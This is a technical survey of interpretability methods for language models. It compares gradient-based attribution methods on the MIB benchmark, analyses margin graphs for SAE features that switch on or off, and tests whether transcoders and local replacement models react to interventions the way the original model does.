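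When two activations $a$ and $b$ both fall from 1 to 0, the output also falls from 1 to 0 whether the model computes $ab$ or $a+b-ab$. With $ab$, the output is 1 only if both activations are 1, whereas with $a+b-ab$ one is enough.

| | Needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of patching $a$ alone | −1 | 0 |
| Exact effect of patching $b$ alone | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient estimate for each | −1 | 0 |
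| Integrated gradients for each, moved together | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total change | −1 | −1 |

Integrated gradients get the total right in both models but give both the same scores. The gradient estimates are right for each activation, but their sums, −2 and 0, are wrong. The second model resembles a transformer in which one attention head takes over when another fails. A score of −0.5 for such a head is a reasonable share of the credit but a wrong prediction of the effect of removing it.

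Scores can also add up to the correct sum when their individual errors cancel. For example, scores of +6 and −5 add up to 1, as do scores of 0.5 and 0.5. Checking the sum can therefore help detect a bug or too few steps, but checking an individual score requires patching that component.

### What the benchmarks show

The most widely shared comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced. A method scores the edges between attention heads and MLPs, and the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring ones as a circuit. It replaces all other edges with their values from a second prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the model's behavior that survives:

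$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

The benchmark repeats this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and reports the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, called the circuit-model distance (CMD). A perfect method has a CMD of zero.

Arora and colleagues added RelP to the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colors, and the easy and hard parts of a school science test called ARC:

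| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Colors | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

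Plain attribution patching, which takes the least compute, ties with RelP for the best average on the benchmark. Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing method, but they reported only the best of several RelP variants. Integrated gradients on activations, which takes the most compute of any method in the table, did worst on both science tests.

Other choices mattered more than the gradient method. Attribution patching had a distance of 0.15 with average activations as the baseline, compared with 0.08 with the second prompt, which the benchmark uses. Scoring whole components instead of edges raised the distance to 0.45, because including a component also includes all its outgoing edges.

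Better gradient estimates help in some models. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Mueller and colleagues measured a CMD of 0.15 for attribution patching, 0.02 for integrated gradients on inputs and 0.01 for integrated gradients on activations. In Gemma 2 2B, the values were 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03. Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since all three methods had a CMD of 0.03 in GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the three models.

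Exact edge patching, which all these methods approximate, scored 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may account for part of the difference. They also note that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing thousands at once. MIB thus tests whether a method selects a good set of edges, and a method can do well without accurately estimating the effect of any single edge.

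Hanna and colleagues found the same separation on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with exact patching than attribution patching's did, with correlations always above 0.8. But its estimation errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all edges matched the exact ranking less well. It did better on roughly the first 50 edges, which was often enough to give more faithful circuits. On subject-verb agreement, attribution patching's circuit was completely unfaithful until it had 1,000 edges, because the method had scored one essential edge, from the token embeddings to the first MLP, too low.

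Results for individual neurons favor RelP more clearly. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect faithfulness with about 200 MLP neurons chosen by RelP. RelP needed one backward pass and outperformed integrated gradients, which used ten, in almost every setting. One exception was SAE features on the residual stream, where RelP brought no improvement.

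Combining scores is another way to improve a ranking. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were both particularly effective.

### Choosing a method and a number of steps

| Method | Passes per pair of prompts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
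| Activation patching | One forward pass per component, plus the two original runs | Exact effect of each component alone |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | Accurate for small enough changes |
| AtP\* | As above, plus under 2 forward and $L$ backward | Exact change in attention weights for queries and keys |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | About $Z$ forward and backward | No guaranteed sum for internal activations |
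| Integrated gradients, activations | About $Z$ forward and backward per layer | Approaches the exact effect of whatever moves together |
| Conductance | About $Z$ forward and backward | Approaches the total change, summed over a full layer of the stream |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | Sums to the output for a zero baseline, with the half rule |

The benchmarks don't support one default for every model, so the choice should depend on a small test in the model under study:

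1. If exact patching is affordable, use it. This is often the case for whole layers, where the changes are large and gradients are least trustworthy.
2. Otherwise, run attribution patching and RelP, using the same baseline as the later tests. Patch the 50 highest-ranked components from each exactly, along with 50 random ones from the rest. Compare estimated and true effects separately for early layers, attention, MLPs and the residual stream, looking at their sizes as well as their correlation.
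3. Keep the cheaper method wherever it agrees with exact patching. If queries or keys fail, recompute the softmax. If important components have scores near zero on a single prompt, add GradDrop. For other failures, use integrated gradients on activations if the effect of each component matters, or conductance if the aim is to divide up the total change.
4. For a ranking of edges, start with five steps. Hanna and colleagues found little improvement beyond three on the tasks they checked. For effect sizes, start with ten midpoints and double the number until the largest scores change by less than 5%. If the method guarantees a sum, that should also be within 5% of the true total. A zero baseline may need many more steps, since the original recommendation for integrated gradients was 20 to 300.
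5. Test the selected components together. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, do this for connections between SAE features by ranking them with integrated gradients, removing progressively more of the weakest ones and plotting the KL divergence from the original model. If the divergence rises sharply when supposedly unimportant connections go, the ranking has missed something, even if every sum was correct.

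## Predicting which features an intervention switches on or off

Each dictionary feature has a cutoff below which its activation is exactly zero. A small upstream change can push a feature past its cutoff, making its activation jump from zero to a sizeable value. Averaging gradients along a path corrects for a curved response but not for a jump like this. An attribution graph also has no node for a feature that switches on, because it contains only the features that were active before the change.

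### Three kinds of cutoff

The encoder computes a score for every feature, and the activation function then keeps some scores and sets the rest to zero. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so a feature's activation rises from zero without a jump when the feature switches on. With JumpReLU, the activation jumps to the feature's learned threshold, and with TopK it jumps to roughly the $k$-th largest score. Lindsey and colleagues found all three to be reasonable choices for transcoders in attribution graphs, so these jumps affect some graphs much more than others.

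TopK also makes features compete. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes it as a rigid constraint on how many features can be active at once. A feature can therefore switch off because other features have higher activations, even if the evidence for it is as strong as before (*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, 2026).

### The margin graph

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied these jumps in pairs of residual-stream SAEs at consecutive layers. The intervention scales down or removes one active feature in the first SAE, and the task is to predict the new activations in the second.

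A feature's margin is the distance its score must move, with all other scores fixed, before it switches on or off. If $p_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest score, then

$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \max(p_{(k+1)},\,0) & \text{if } j \text{ is active} \\ p_j - \max(p_{(k)},\,0) & \text{if } j \text{ is inactive} \end{cases}$$

Active features have positive margins and inactive ones have negative margins. For JumpReLU, the margin is simply the score minus the feature's threshold.

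Let $v$ be the change that the intervention makes to the stream, $J$ the Jacobian of the whole block (including the residual connection) and $E$ the second SAE's encoder matrix. The predicted change in the scores is $\widehat{\Delta p} = EJv$. Li compares two ways of turning it into activations:

$$\hat z^{\,\text{standard}} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat z^{\,\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}(p + \widehat{\Delta p})$$

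Here $z$ holds the activations before the intervention, and $P$ sets the change to zero for every feature that was inactive. This standard graph keeps the original set of active features. The margin graph updates all the scores, including those of inactive features, and then selects the top $k$ again.

A dictionary with four features and $k=2$ shows the difference:

| Feature | Score before | Margin | Predicted change | Score after | Standard graph | Margin graph |
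|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6.1 | −0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| B | 4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 |
| C | 3.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| D | 1 | −3 | +0.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

B's score falls below C's, so C becomes active in its place even though C's score hasn't changed. D's score rises the most, but D stays inactive because it started too far below the cutoff. If the predicted scores are right, the margin graph is exact. The standard graph's error is 96% of the length of the true change in the activations, so it does barely better than predicting no change.

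The margin graph is exact when the block is affine along the intervention, meaning that its output changes at a constant rate as the intervention grows. The gradient then predicts the new scores exactly, and applying TopK to those scores gives the exact activations. Any error in the margin graph must therefore come from the block's curvature. AtP\* similarly computes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for the rest.

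### How often the active set changes

Li removed each active feature in turn at 512 token positions and compared the predicted activations with the true ones. The error is the length of the difference between the two, divided by the length of the true change, so predicting no change gives an error of 1. The third column gives the share of the squared change that came from features switching on or off, averaged over the cases where at least one feature switched.

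| SAE pair | Active set changed | Share of the change | Standard graph, median error | Margin graph, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3–4 | 84% | 77% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1–2 | 74% | 84% | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4–5 | 89% | 75% | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6–7 | 89% | 73% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4 | 88% | 80% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
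| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4, ReLU | 69% | 5% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

All the pairs except the last use TopK. Features switch on or off so often in these pairs because 32,768 features compete for 16 or 32 places, and one of them is nearly always just below the cutoff. When a feature switched on or off, its activation changed 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as its score at the median.

With ReLU, features also crossed their cutoff in most cases, but this hardly mattered because their activations rose from zero or fell to zero without jumping. The standard graph's error was about a tenth of its error with the TopK SAEs on the same model and layers. The two sets of SAEs were also trained differently, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Li didn't test JumpReLU, the activation function that Ameisen and colleagues used. JumpReLU activations also jump at the cutoff, but whether a feature is active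 doesn't depend on how it ranks against the others, so the TopK figures may overstate how often JumpReLU features switch.

Gentler interventions switch fewer features. When Li reduced a feature by 10% instead of removing it, the set of active features changed in 19–25% of cases, and the standard graph's median error on the first pair fell to 0.017. That median mostly reflects cases in which no feature switched, so it provides little information about the error when features do switch.

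Gradients work well for features that stay active. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the input and output of an MLP in Pythia-410M. For pairs of active input and output features, they lowered the input feature's activation by 1, a large change given a median activation of 2.5. The Jacobian predicted the size of the output feature's change almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. Their training encouraged a sparse Jacobian, which also made the relationships somewhat more linear than with ordinary SAEs.

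### How reliable the predictions are

Most of the margin graph's advantage comes from recomputing the cutoff from the updated scores. Li ran a control that updated every score but kept the old cutoff. In the four-feature example, this would switch B off without switching C on. On the first SAE pair, with removals and partial reductions pooled, the control's median error was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

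Predicting which features switch on also requires both the margin and the predicted change in score. Li ranked the inactive features on this pair by how likely they were to switch on, then selected as many from the top as actually switched on. Ranking by margin alone found 43% of the features that switched on, and ranking by the predicted rise in score alone found under 3%. Ranking by the predicted new score, which combines the two, found 85%.

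A bound on the block's curvature shows which predictions are safe. If the Jacobian changes by at most $L_v t\lVert v\rVert$ after a fraction $t$ of the intervention, the error in feature $j$'s predicted score is at most

$$\varepsilon_j = \tfrac12\,\lVert e_j\rVert\, L_v\,\lVert v\rVert^2$$

where $e_j$ is the feature's encoder vector. A feature cannot switch unexpectedly if its predicted margin is larger than its own $\varepsilon_j$ plus the largest $\varepsilon$ on the other side of the cutoff. Li estimated $L_v$ from three points along each intervention, which doesn't guarantee a true bound. Even so, the check accepted 59–87% of the predicted on and off states on held-out positions, and none was wrong. It accepted only 32–57% of the features predicted to be active, however, and these are usually the ones that matter.

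Curvature matters more for larger interventions. On the first pair, the margin graph's error rose from 0.347 when Li removed two features together to 0.498 with eight and 0.670 with all 16 active features. The last figure was slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Integrated gradients with five steps, followed by a new selection, reduced the error from 0.670 to 0.124.

### The cost of selecting again

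The simplest alternative is to rerun the block with the feature changed, which gives the exact answer. On an A100 GPU, rerunning the block for 48 interventions at one position took 2.9 milliseconds, while the margin graph took 10.3. The standard graph took almost as long, at 10.2, because computing the derivatives takes most of the time. On the GPU, the margin graph remained slower than rerunning the block, even at 768 interventions. On an Apple M4 processor, it was faster from 192 interventions onward.

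The margin graph also loses much of the sparsity that makes attribution graphs manageable. With 16 active features in each SAE, the standard graph has 256 edges per position. The margin graph has about 524,000, because it also keeps an edge to every inactive feature. Li recommends rerunning the block when only the new activations matter. The margin graph is more useful for explaining why a feature switched.

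### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

Li also tested whether the more accurate activations gave a better prediction of the model's output. The task was subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", and the output quantity was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. Li inserted each method's predicted activations at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, kept the SAE's reconstruction error from before the intervention, and ran the remaining layers. These are the mean errors over 4,893 interventions that had a noticeable true effect:

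| Activations inserted at layer 4 | Mean error (logits) |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus randomly chosen features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| True activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worse than predicting no change, but so did the true activations. Mispredicted features therefore can't be the main cause. The test held the reconstruction error constant, although it changes whenever features switch:

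$$\Delta x = W_{dec}\,\Delta z + \Delta\varepsilon$$

In the four-feature example, suppose that B and C write along perpendicular unit vectors. Replacing B with C then moves the reconstruction by about 5.6, even though no score changed by more than 0.8. If the true stream hardly moved, the reconstruction error must change to cancel most of the jump. In the public TopK pairs, the features that switched moved the reconstruction a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times as far as the whole stream moved. In the ReLU pair, the ratio was 0.045.

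The standard graph leaves out both the jumps and the change in reconstruction error that would cancel them, so its two omissions partly offset each other. The margin graph restores only the jumps. This result comes from one task on one pair of SAEs in a very small model, but the problem applies to any trace that treats the errors as constants, including the local replacement model. Once an intervention switches features on or off, the stored errors no longer match the activations.

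### From one layer to many

Li extended the test to two blocks by removing or scaling down a feature at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and predicting the activations at layer 5. The errors below pool removals with reductions of 50% and 10%, so they aren't directly comparable with the one-block errors for removals alone. The methods differed in what they passed on from layer 4:

| Passed on from layer 4 | Median error at layer 5 |
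|---|---|
| Standard graph's feature changes, decoded | 0.884 |
| Margin graph's feature changes, decoded | 0.999 |
| True feature changes, decoded | 0.996 |
| Gradient estimate of the change in the stream | 0.053 |
| True change in the stream | 0.029 |

Even the true feature changes were almost useless, because decoding them leaves out the change in the reconstruction error. A prediction across several layers should therefore track the change in the residual stream and convert it to features only at the layer of interest. The result is less useful as an explanation, however, because it no longer shows which features at layer 4 carried the effect.

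The error of 0.053 shouldn't be extrapolated to dozens of layers. A deeper model has more blocks whose curvature can add to the error. Li also measured effects only at the token position of the intervention, so the figure excludes errors that attention carries to later tokens.

Decoded features may also fail less severely with transcoders, because transcoders replace only the MLP's part of the stream. Inside a local replacement model, scores respond linearly to earlier features, so by Li's theorem, selecting again would predict the next layer's features exactly. Predicting features beyond that layer means applying the cutoffs at every layer in turn. This amounts to rerunning the local replacement model, and its stored errors would still be out of date.

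### Suppressed features

Inactive features matter even when nobody intervenes, because a model's answer can depend on a feature that other features have switched off. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for familiar people and questions suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph leaves out inactive features by default.

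A graph can still show a suppressing feature. In an image generator's graph for a cat feature, *DifFRACT* found a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and has many negative edges that suppress the dog features. Turning one animal into the other required changing this suppressor as well as the animal features. But if a suppressor reduces its target's activation to zero, the graph omits both the target and the edge that would explain its absence.

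Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand if they suspect it matters. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, and an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active in at least one prompt. They also suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active.

The margin graph could reduce the computation needed for that search, since it predicts which features switch on when each active feature is removed. Li didn't test this use, and it would have two weaknesses. With TopK, a feature can switch on just because a competitor dropped out, so only features whose own score rises may have been suppressed by the removed feature. The search would also miss features that stay off when any one of their suppressors is removed. For example, if a feature has a score of 2 and a threshold of 5,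 and two suppressors each lower its score by 2, removing either one raises the score only to 4.

Features just below the cutoff also affect whether two dictionaries give the same graph. Li trained SAEs on the same data from different random starts and rewrote one SAE's graph in terms of the other's features. The rewritten graph reproduced 85% of the original's squared edge weights with all the second SAE's features, but only 47% with just the active ones. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop. A feature's absence from a graph may therefore depend on the random start as well as on the model.

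Combining many prompts doesn't automatically reveal suppression either. The raw weights between features include many connections that never matter, because the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by multiplying each weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how strongly the features are active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

If feature $i$ always switches feature $j$ off, the product $a_i a_j$ is always zero, so the filter removes the connection.

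## Testing whether the corrected model reacts like the original

The local replacement model matches the original exactly on the prompt, but its stored errors are constants, so the match doesn't show that both models would react to a change in the same way. To test this, we make the same change in both and compare the results. If the input $x$ of one MLP changes by $\delta$, the transcoder's output changes by $\mathrm{TC}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{TC}(x)$, with or without the stored error. The MLP's own output changes by $\mathrm{MLP}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{MLP}(x)$, and mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the two changes agree. A trace depends on that agreement, since an edge from feature A to feature B implies that B would be weaker without A.

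### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) presents a small example in which a transcoder gives correct outputs for the wrong reason. The original model computes the absolute value of each input with two neurons, $|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. Most inputs are zero, and the rest lie between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a sparsity penalty recovers these neurons almost exactly.

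Olah then made one fixed point, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognizes the whole point and outputs it:

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

The transcoder can learn a feature for a single repeated input, even though the original model has no corresponding unit. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one feature is active on that input instead of three. Olah calls this a datapoint feature and found that whether one forms depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

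With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the datapoint feature on its own gives:

| First three inputs | True output | Datapoint feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.8, 1, 1) | (0.8, 1, 1) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The reconstruction error at the repeated point is zero, but lowering one input by 0.2 lowers all three outputs. This reaction has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the true one, and its squared error is twice the true reaction's squared length, so predicting no reaction would halve the squared error. An attribution graph for this input would credit each output equally to all three inputs, although each output depends on only one.

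Language models memorize some passages, and a datapoint feature for one of those would be faithful. Such a feature misleads only when the transcoder has memorized something the model hasn't. A transcoder's mechanism can also diverge only so far from the model's, because it has to match the true activations after a single layer. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to agree on the contents of memory after every step.

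### Matching the Jacobian

At the repeated point, the true Jacobian for the first three entries is the identity matrix, while the datapoint feature's is a block of ones. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}-J_{\mathrm{TC}}\rVert_F^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v-J_{\mathrm{TC}}\,v\rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance one. Computing full Jacobians would take an enormous amount of computation, but backpropagation can compute their products with a few random vectors using very little. With the penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the three repeated inputs were still slightly rotated.

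A transcoder might lower this penalty artificially through features with large weights and very negative biases, which barely activate but still shape the gradient. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because if the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains small terms unrelated to the feature in use. The penalty also matches slopes only at the training points, so it doesn't guarantee that the transcoder reacts correctly to a large change. Olah asks readers to treat the whole note as preliminary, with low confidence.

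*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how well the slopes match in a real model, although it didn't test interventions. It treated the two Jacobians as vectors and computed their cosine similarity, which was about 0.3 for a transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Features that closely copy a single MLP neuron reached 0.3 on their own, while all the others together reached only about 0.05.

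A value of 0.3 means that the MLP's and the transcoder's responses to small random changes are only weakly correlated. The test may be too harsh, because real changes don't point in random directions and some of the true Jacobian may be the interference that Olah would leave out. But a value this low is poor support for treating the non-neuron features as steps in the model's computation. Many of these features also depend on the random initialization. When the researchers trained two transcoders on this layer from different initializations, each with a million features, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and roughly half of those were copies of neurons.

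The paper also briefly examined open cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper suggests this may mean the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but the evidence is weak because a feature that correctly combined neurons from several layers wouldn't resemble any one of them either.

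### Disturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues tested whole local replacement models of their 18-layer model by disturbing them and the original in the same way:

1. Freeze the attention patterns in the original at their values on the prompt, as in the local replacement model.
2. Apply the same change to both models at one layer and one token position.
3. Run both models to the end. The replacement may switch on features that were inactive before.
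4. At each later layer, subtract the activations of the undisturbed run. This gives a net change $u$ for the original and $\hat u$ for the replacement.
5. Compare $u$ and $\hat u$ by their cosine similarity and by the squared error $\lVert\hat u-u\rVert^2/\lVert u\rVert^2$.

The researchers used three kinds of change. The first, in a random direction, may fall mostly into dimensions that the model hardly uses. The second, along a feature's encoder vector, has the opposite problem, because the replacement is most sensitive in those directions. The third changes an upstream feature, and the researchers consider it the closest to what happens on real text.

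One layer after the disturbance, the cosine was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4. The more detailed results put the cosine at 60–80% for the largest dictionary. For a single pair of changes, the two measures are linked through the ratio of lengths $r = \lVert\hat u\rVert/\lVert u\rVert$:

$$\frac{\lVert\hat u-u\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2} = 1+r^2-2r\cos(u,\hat u)$$

A cosine of 0.8 with the correct length gives a squared error of exactly 0.4, so a wrong direction alone could account for the error at this stage. Predicting no change gives an error of 1. The replacement has a lower error only when $r$, the length of its predicted change divided by the correct length, is less than twice the cosine. With a cosine of 0.5 and three times the correct length, the squared error is 7.

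The discrepancies compounded with distance from the disturbance. The direction got gradually worse, to a similar extent for all dictionary sizes, though there were signs that it was slightly worse for larger dictionaries. The errors in magnitude became what Ameisen and colleagues call catastrophic, and they were worse for larger dictionaries. But larger dictionaries have lower reconstruction error and higher replacement scores, so neither measure can be used to pick the dictionary that reacts most like the model.

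Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosines to cross-layer transcoders. Squared error depends on the size of the disturbance, so Ameisen and colleagues scaled each disturbance to change the next layer by a fixed proportion of its length. Per-layer transcoders had lower squared error one layer after the disturbance, but in the largest per-layer transcoders it grew slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that cross-layer transcoders may benefit from their shorter paths.

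### Frozen normalization and the size of the reaction

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the magnitudes go wrong because the local replacement model has no working normalization. In the original model, a disturbance that lengthens the residual stream also raises the normalization denominator, which limits the size of the next layer's input. The local replacement model freezes the denominator, so it loses this limit.

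Suppose the stream always points in the same direction and each layer lengthens it by 20%. A disturbance then makes it 50% longer at one layer. In the original model, normalization removes the extra length from each later layer's input, so those layers add what they would have added anyway and the deviation keeps its size. With frozen denominators, each later layer's input is 50% too large. If the layers respond in proportion, the deviation grows by 20% per layer, and after ten layers it is 6.2 times as long as in the original. The cosine similarity between the two deviations is still 1, but the squared error is 27 times the squared length of the original model's deviation.

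Running the replacement with live denominators would be an easy test of this explanation. The stored errors would still guarantee exact agreement on the undisturbed prompt, because live denominators take the same values there as frozen ones. If the magnitudes recover, much of the problem comes from freezing the denominators, and the dictionaries are better than they look. The edges of the graph would remain exact only for the frozen version.

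### What the residual connection contributes to the cosine

The cosine similarity measured one layer after a disturbance can also overstate how closely the replacement model matches the original. If researchers compare residual streams, the change in each model includes the disturbance itself, which the residual connection carries forward unchanged, so part of the change matches regardless of how accurate the dictionaries are.

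Take a disturbance of length 1 and a layer whose reaction is perpendicular to it and has length 0.6, about the ratio estimated earlier for late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Two hypothetical replacements would score as follows:

| Replacement's reaction | Cosine of net change | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct length, cosine of 0.3 with the true reaction | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| None at all | 0.86 | 0.26 |

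The replacement in the first row gets the layer's reaction mostly wrong, yet it scores close to what Ameisen and colleagues measured. A replacement that doesn't react at all scores even higher. A cosine of 0.8 therefore needs a baseline, and the natural one is a replacement whose MLP outputs are all constants, which, like the corrected model, matches the original perfectly on the undisturbed prompt. These results don't show that their transcoders were as inaccurate as the replacement in the first row, because the scores depend on how strongly the layers react.

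### Constrained and iterative patching

Most researchers who use attribution graphs check a particular path instead of running this general test. They change a feature in the original model and see what changes downstream. This takes some care with a cross-layer transcoder because one feature writes to many layers.

Adding a feature's decoder vector at every layer it writes to as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model its contribution at layer 2 causes its contribution at layer 3. Changing layer 2 already produces the layer 3 contribution, and the decoder then adds it again.

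Constrained patching avoids this. Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers that ends at layer $e$, multiply the feature's activation $a_s$ by a factor $M$, and fix every MLP output in the range in advance:

$$\tilde y^{\,l} = y^{\,l} + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{dec,s}^{\,l}, \qquad l \le e$$

Here $y^l$ is the MLP output from the undisturbed run and $W_{dec,s}^{\,l}$ is the feature's decoder for layer $l$. The layers after $e$ compute as usual, with attention patterns still frozen. Within the range, no MLP can react to the intervention.

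No single choice of $e$ captures a feature's entire effect, because a range that ends early leaves out some of what the feature writes, and one that ends late blocks the reactions that the experiment is supposed to test. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through later features, such as "say _A" and "say DAG", in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect on the answer to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended further.

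Iterative patching lets the effects spread within the range by recomputing the features at each layer from the altered stream and decoding them before moving on to the next layer. This includes the knock-on effects, but only as the dictionaries predict them, and the repeated encoding and decoding can produce cascading errors. Constrained patching is the better test of an edge because all the reactions it measures come from the original model.

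### Direct edges pass almost automatically

Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of a token. If we inhibit A and B weakens, that is little evidence for the graph, because the edge from A to B is A's linear contribution to B's input, and removing A's output takes away exactly that amount. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this test is nearly certain to confirm the edge, and is guaranteed to when the patching range ends at B's own layer. The effects on C and the token are informative because they depend on how the real MLPs respond.

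Strictly, the guarantee also requires frozen normalization. In the earlier two-layer attribution graph example, feature 1 contributes 5 of feature 2's activation of 8. Removing feature 1 changes the stream from (1, 7) to (1, 2). With the old denominator of 5, feature 2 falls to 3, matching the edge's contribution of 5. Recomputing the denominator gives 1.58, and feature 2 rises to 9.5. This is an extreme case, because feature 1 supplied most of the stream. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, changing one feature usually changes the denominator very little, but an intervention on a large group of features at many times their normal strength may change it a lot.

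### Why interventions need exaggerated strengths

Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little to notice, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set features to the negative of their original value, and sometimes to a larger negative multiple. In the acronym example, multiplying the "say _A" group by −1 had only a minor effect, while multiplying it by −5 had a clear one. That group contains a single feature, whereas "say D_" contains six. To switch on an inactive feature, they often set its activation well above its typical range.

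Their explanation is that the features capture only part of each mechanism. If a dictionary finds a third of what the model uses to represent "A", removing that third leaves the other two thirds in place. Flat regions around real activations could have the same effect, because a small change to an activation there makes little difference downstream.

Multiplying a feature's activation by −5 changes it by six times its original value, so the result can support the sign of a path but not the size of its edges. An intervention this strong may also push the model into a state that never occurs on real text.

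### How well graphs predict interventions

The graphs predict the effects of removing features fairly well. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, using constrained patching over the feature's own layer and the next two. The relative change in each downstream feature had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the removed feature's influence on it in the graph. Few pairs of features had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect. In a similar test on the model's output, total influence over all paths predicted the effect of removing a feature better than the direct edge did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

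A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it doesn't test the size of the predicted effects. The test also ignored signs, because the influence measure has none. Some of the pairs are presumably linked by strong direct edges, and those pairs pass almost automatically. The correlation supports using the graph to decide which features to examine, but it isn't evidence that the graph gives the size of an effect accurately, especially many layers away.

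Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results over many layers seem at odds with their successful case studies. Part of the explanation is that, by their own account, they usually changed several features together, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and used the patching range with the largest effect. The graphs make much finer predictions than these experiments tested. They conclude that the circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, with good predictions a few layers downstream and much worse ones further away.

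This is plausible on statistical grounds. Suppose each feature's predicted effect is 1 and the prediction has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The sign is then right for 84% of single features. For a group of six, the total effect is 6 but the error's standard deviation is only about 2.4, so the sign is right over 99% of the time. Choosing the best patching range also helps, because the largest of several noisy results tends to be large even if the true effect is small.

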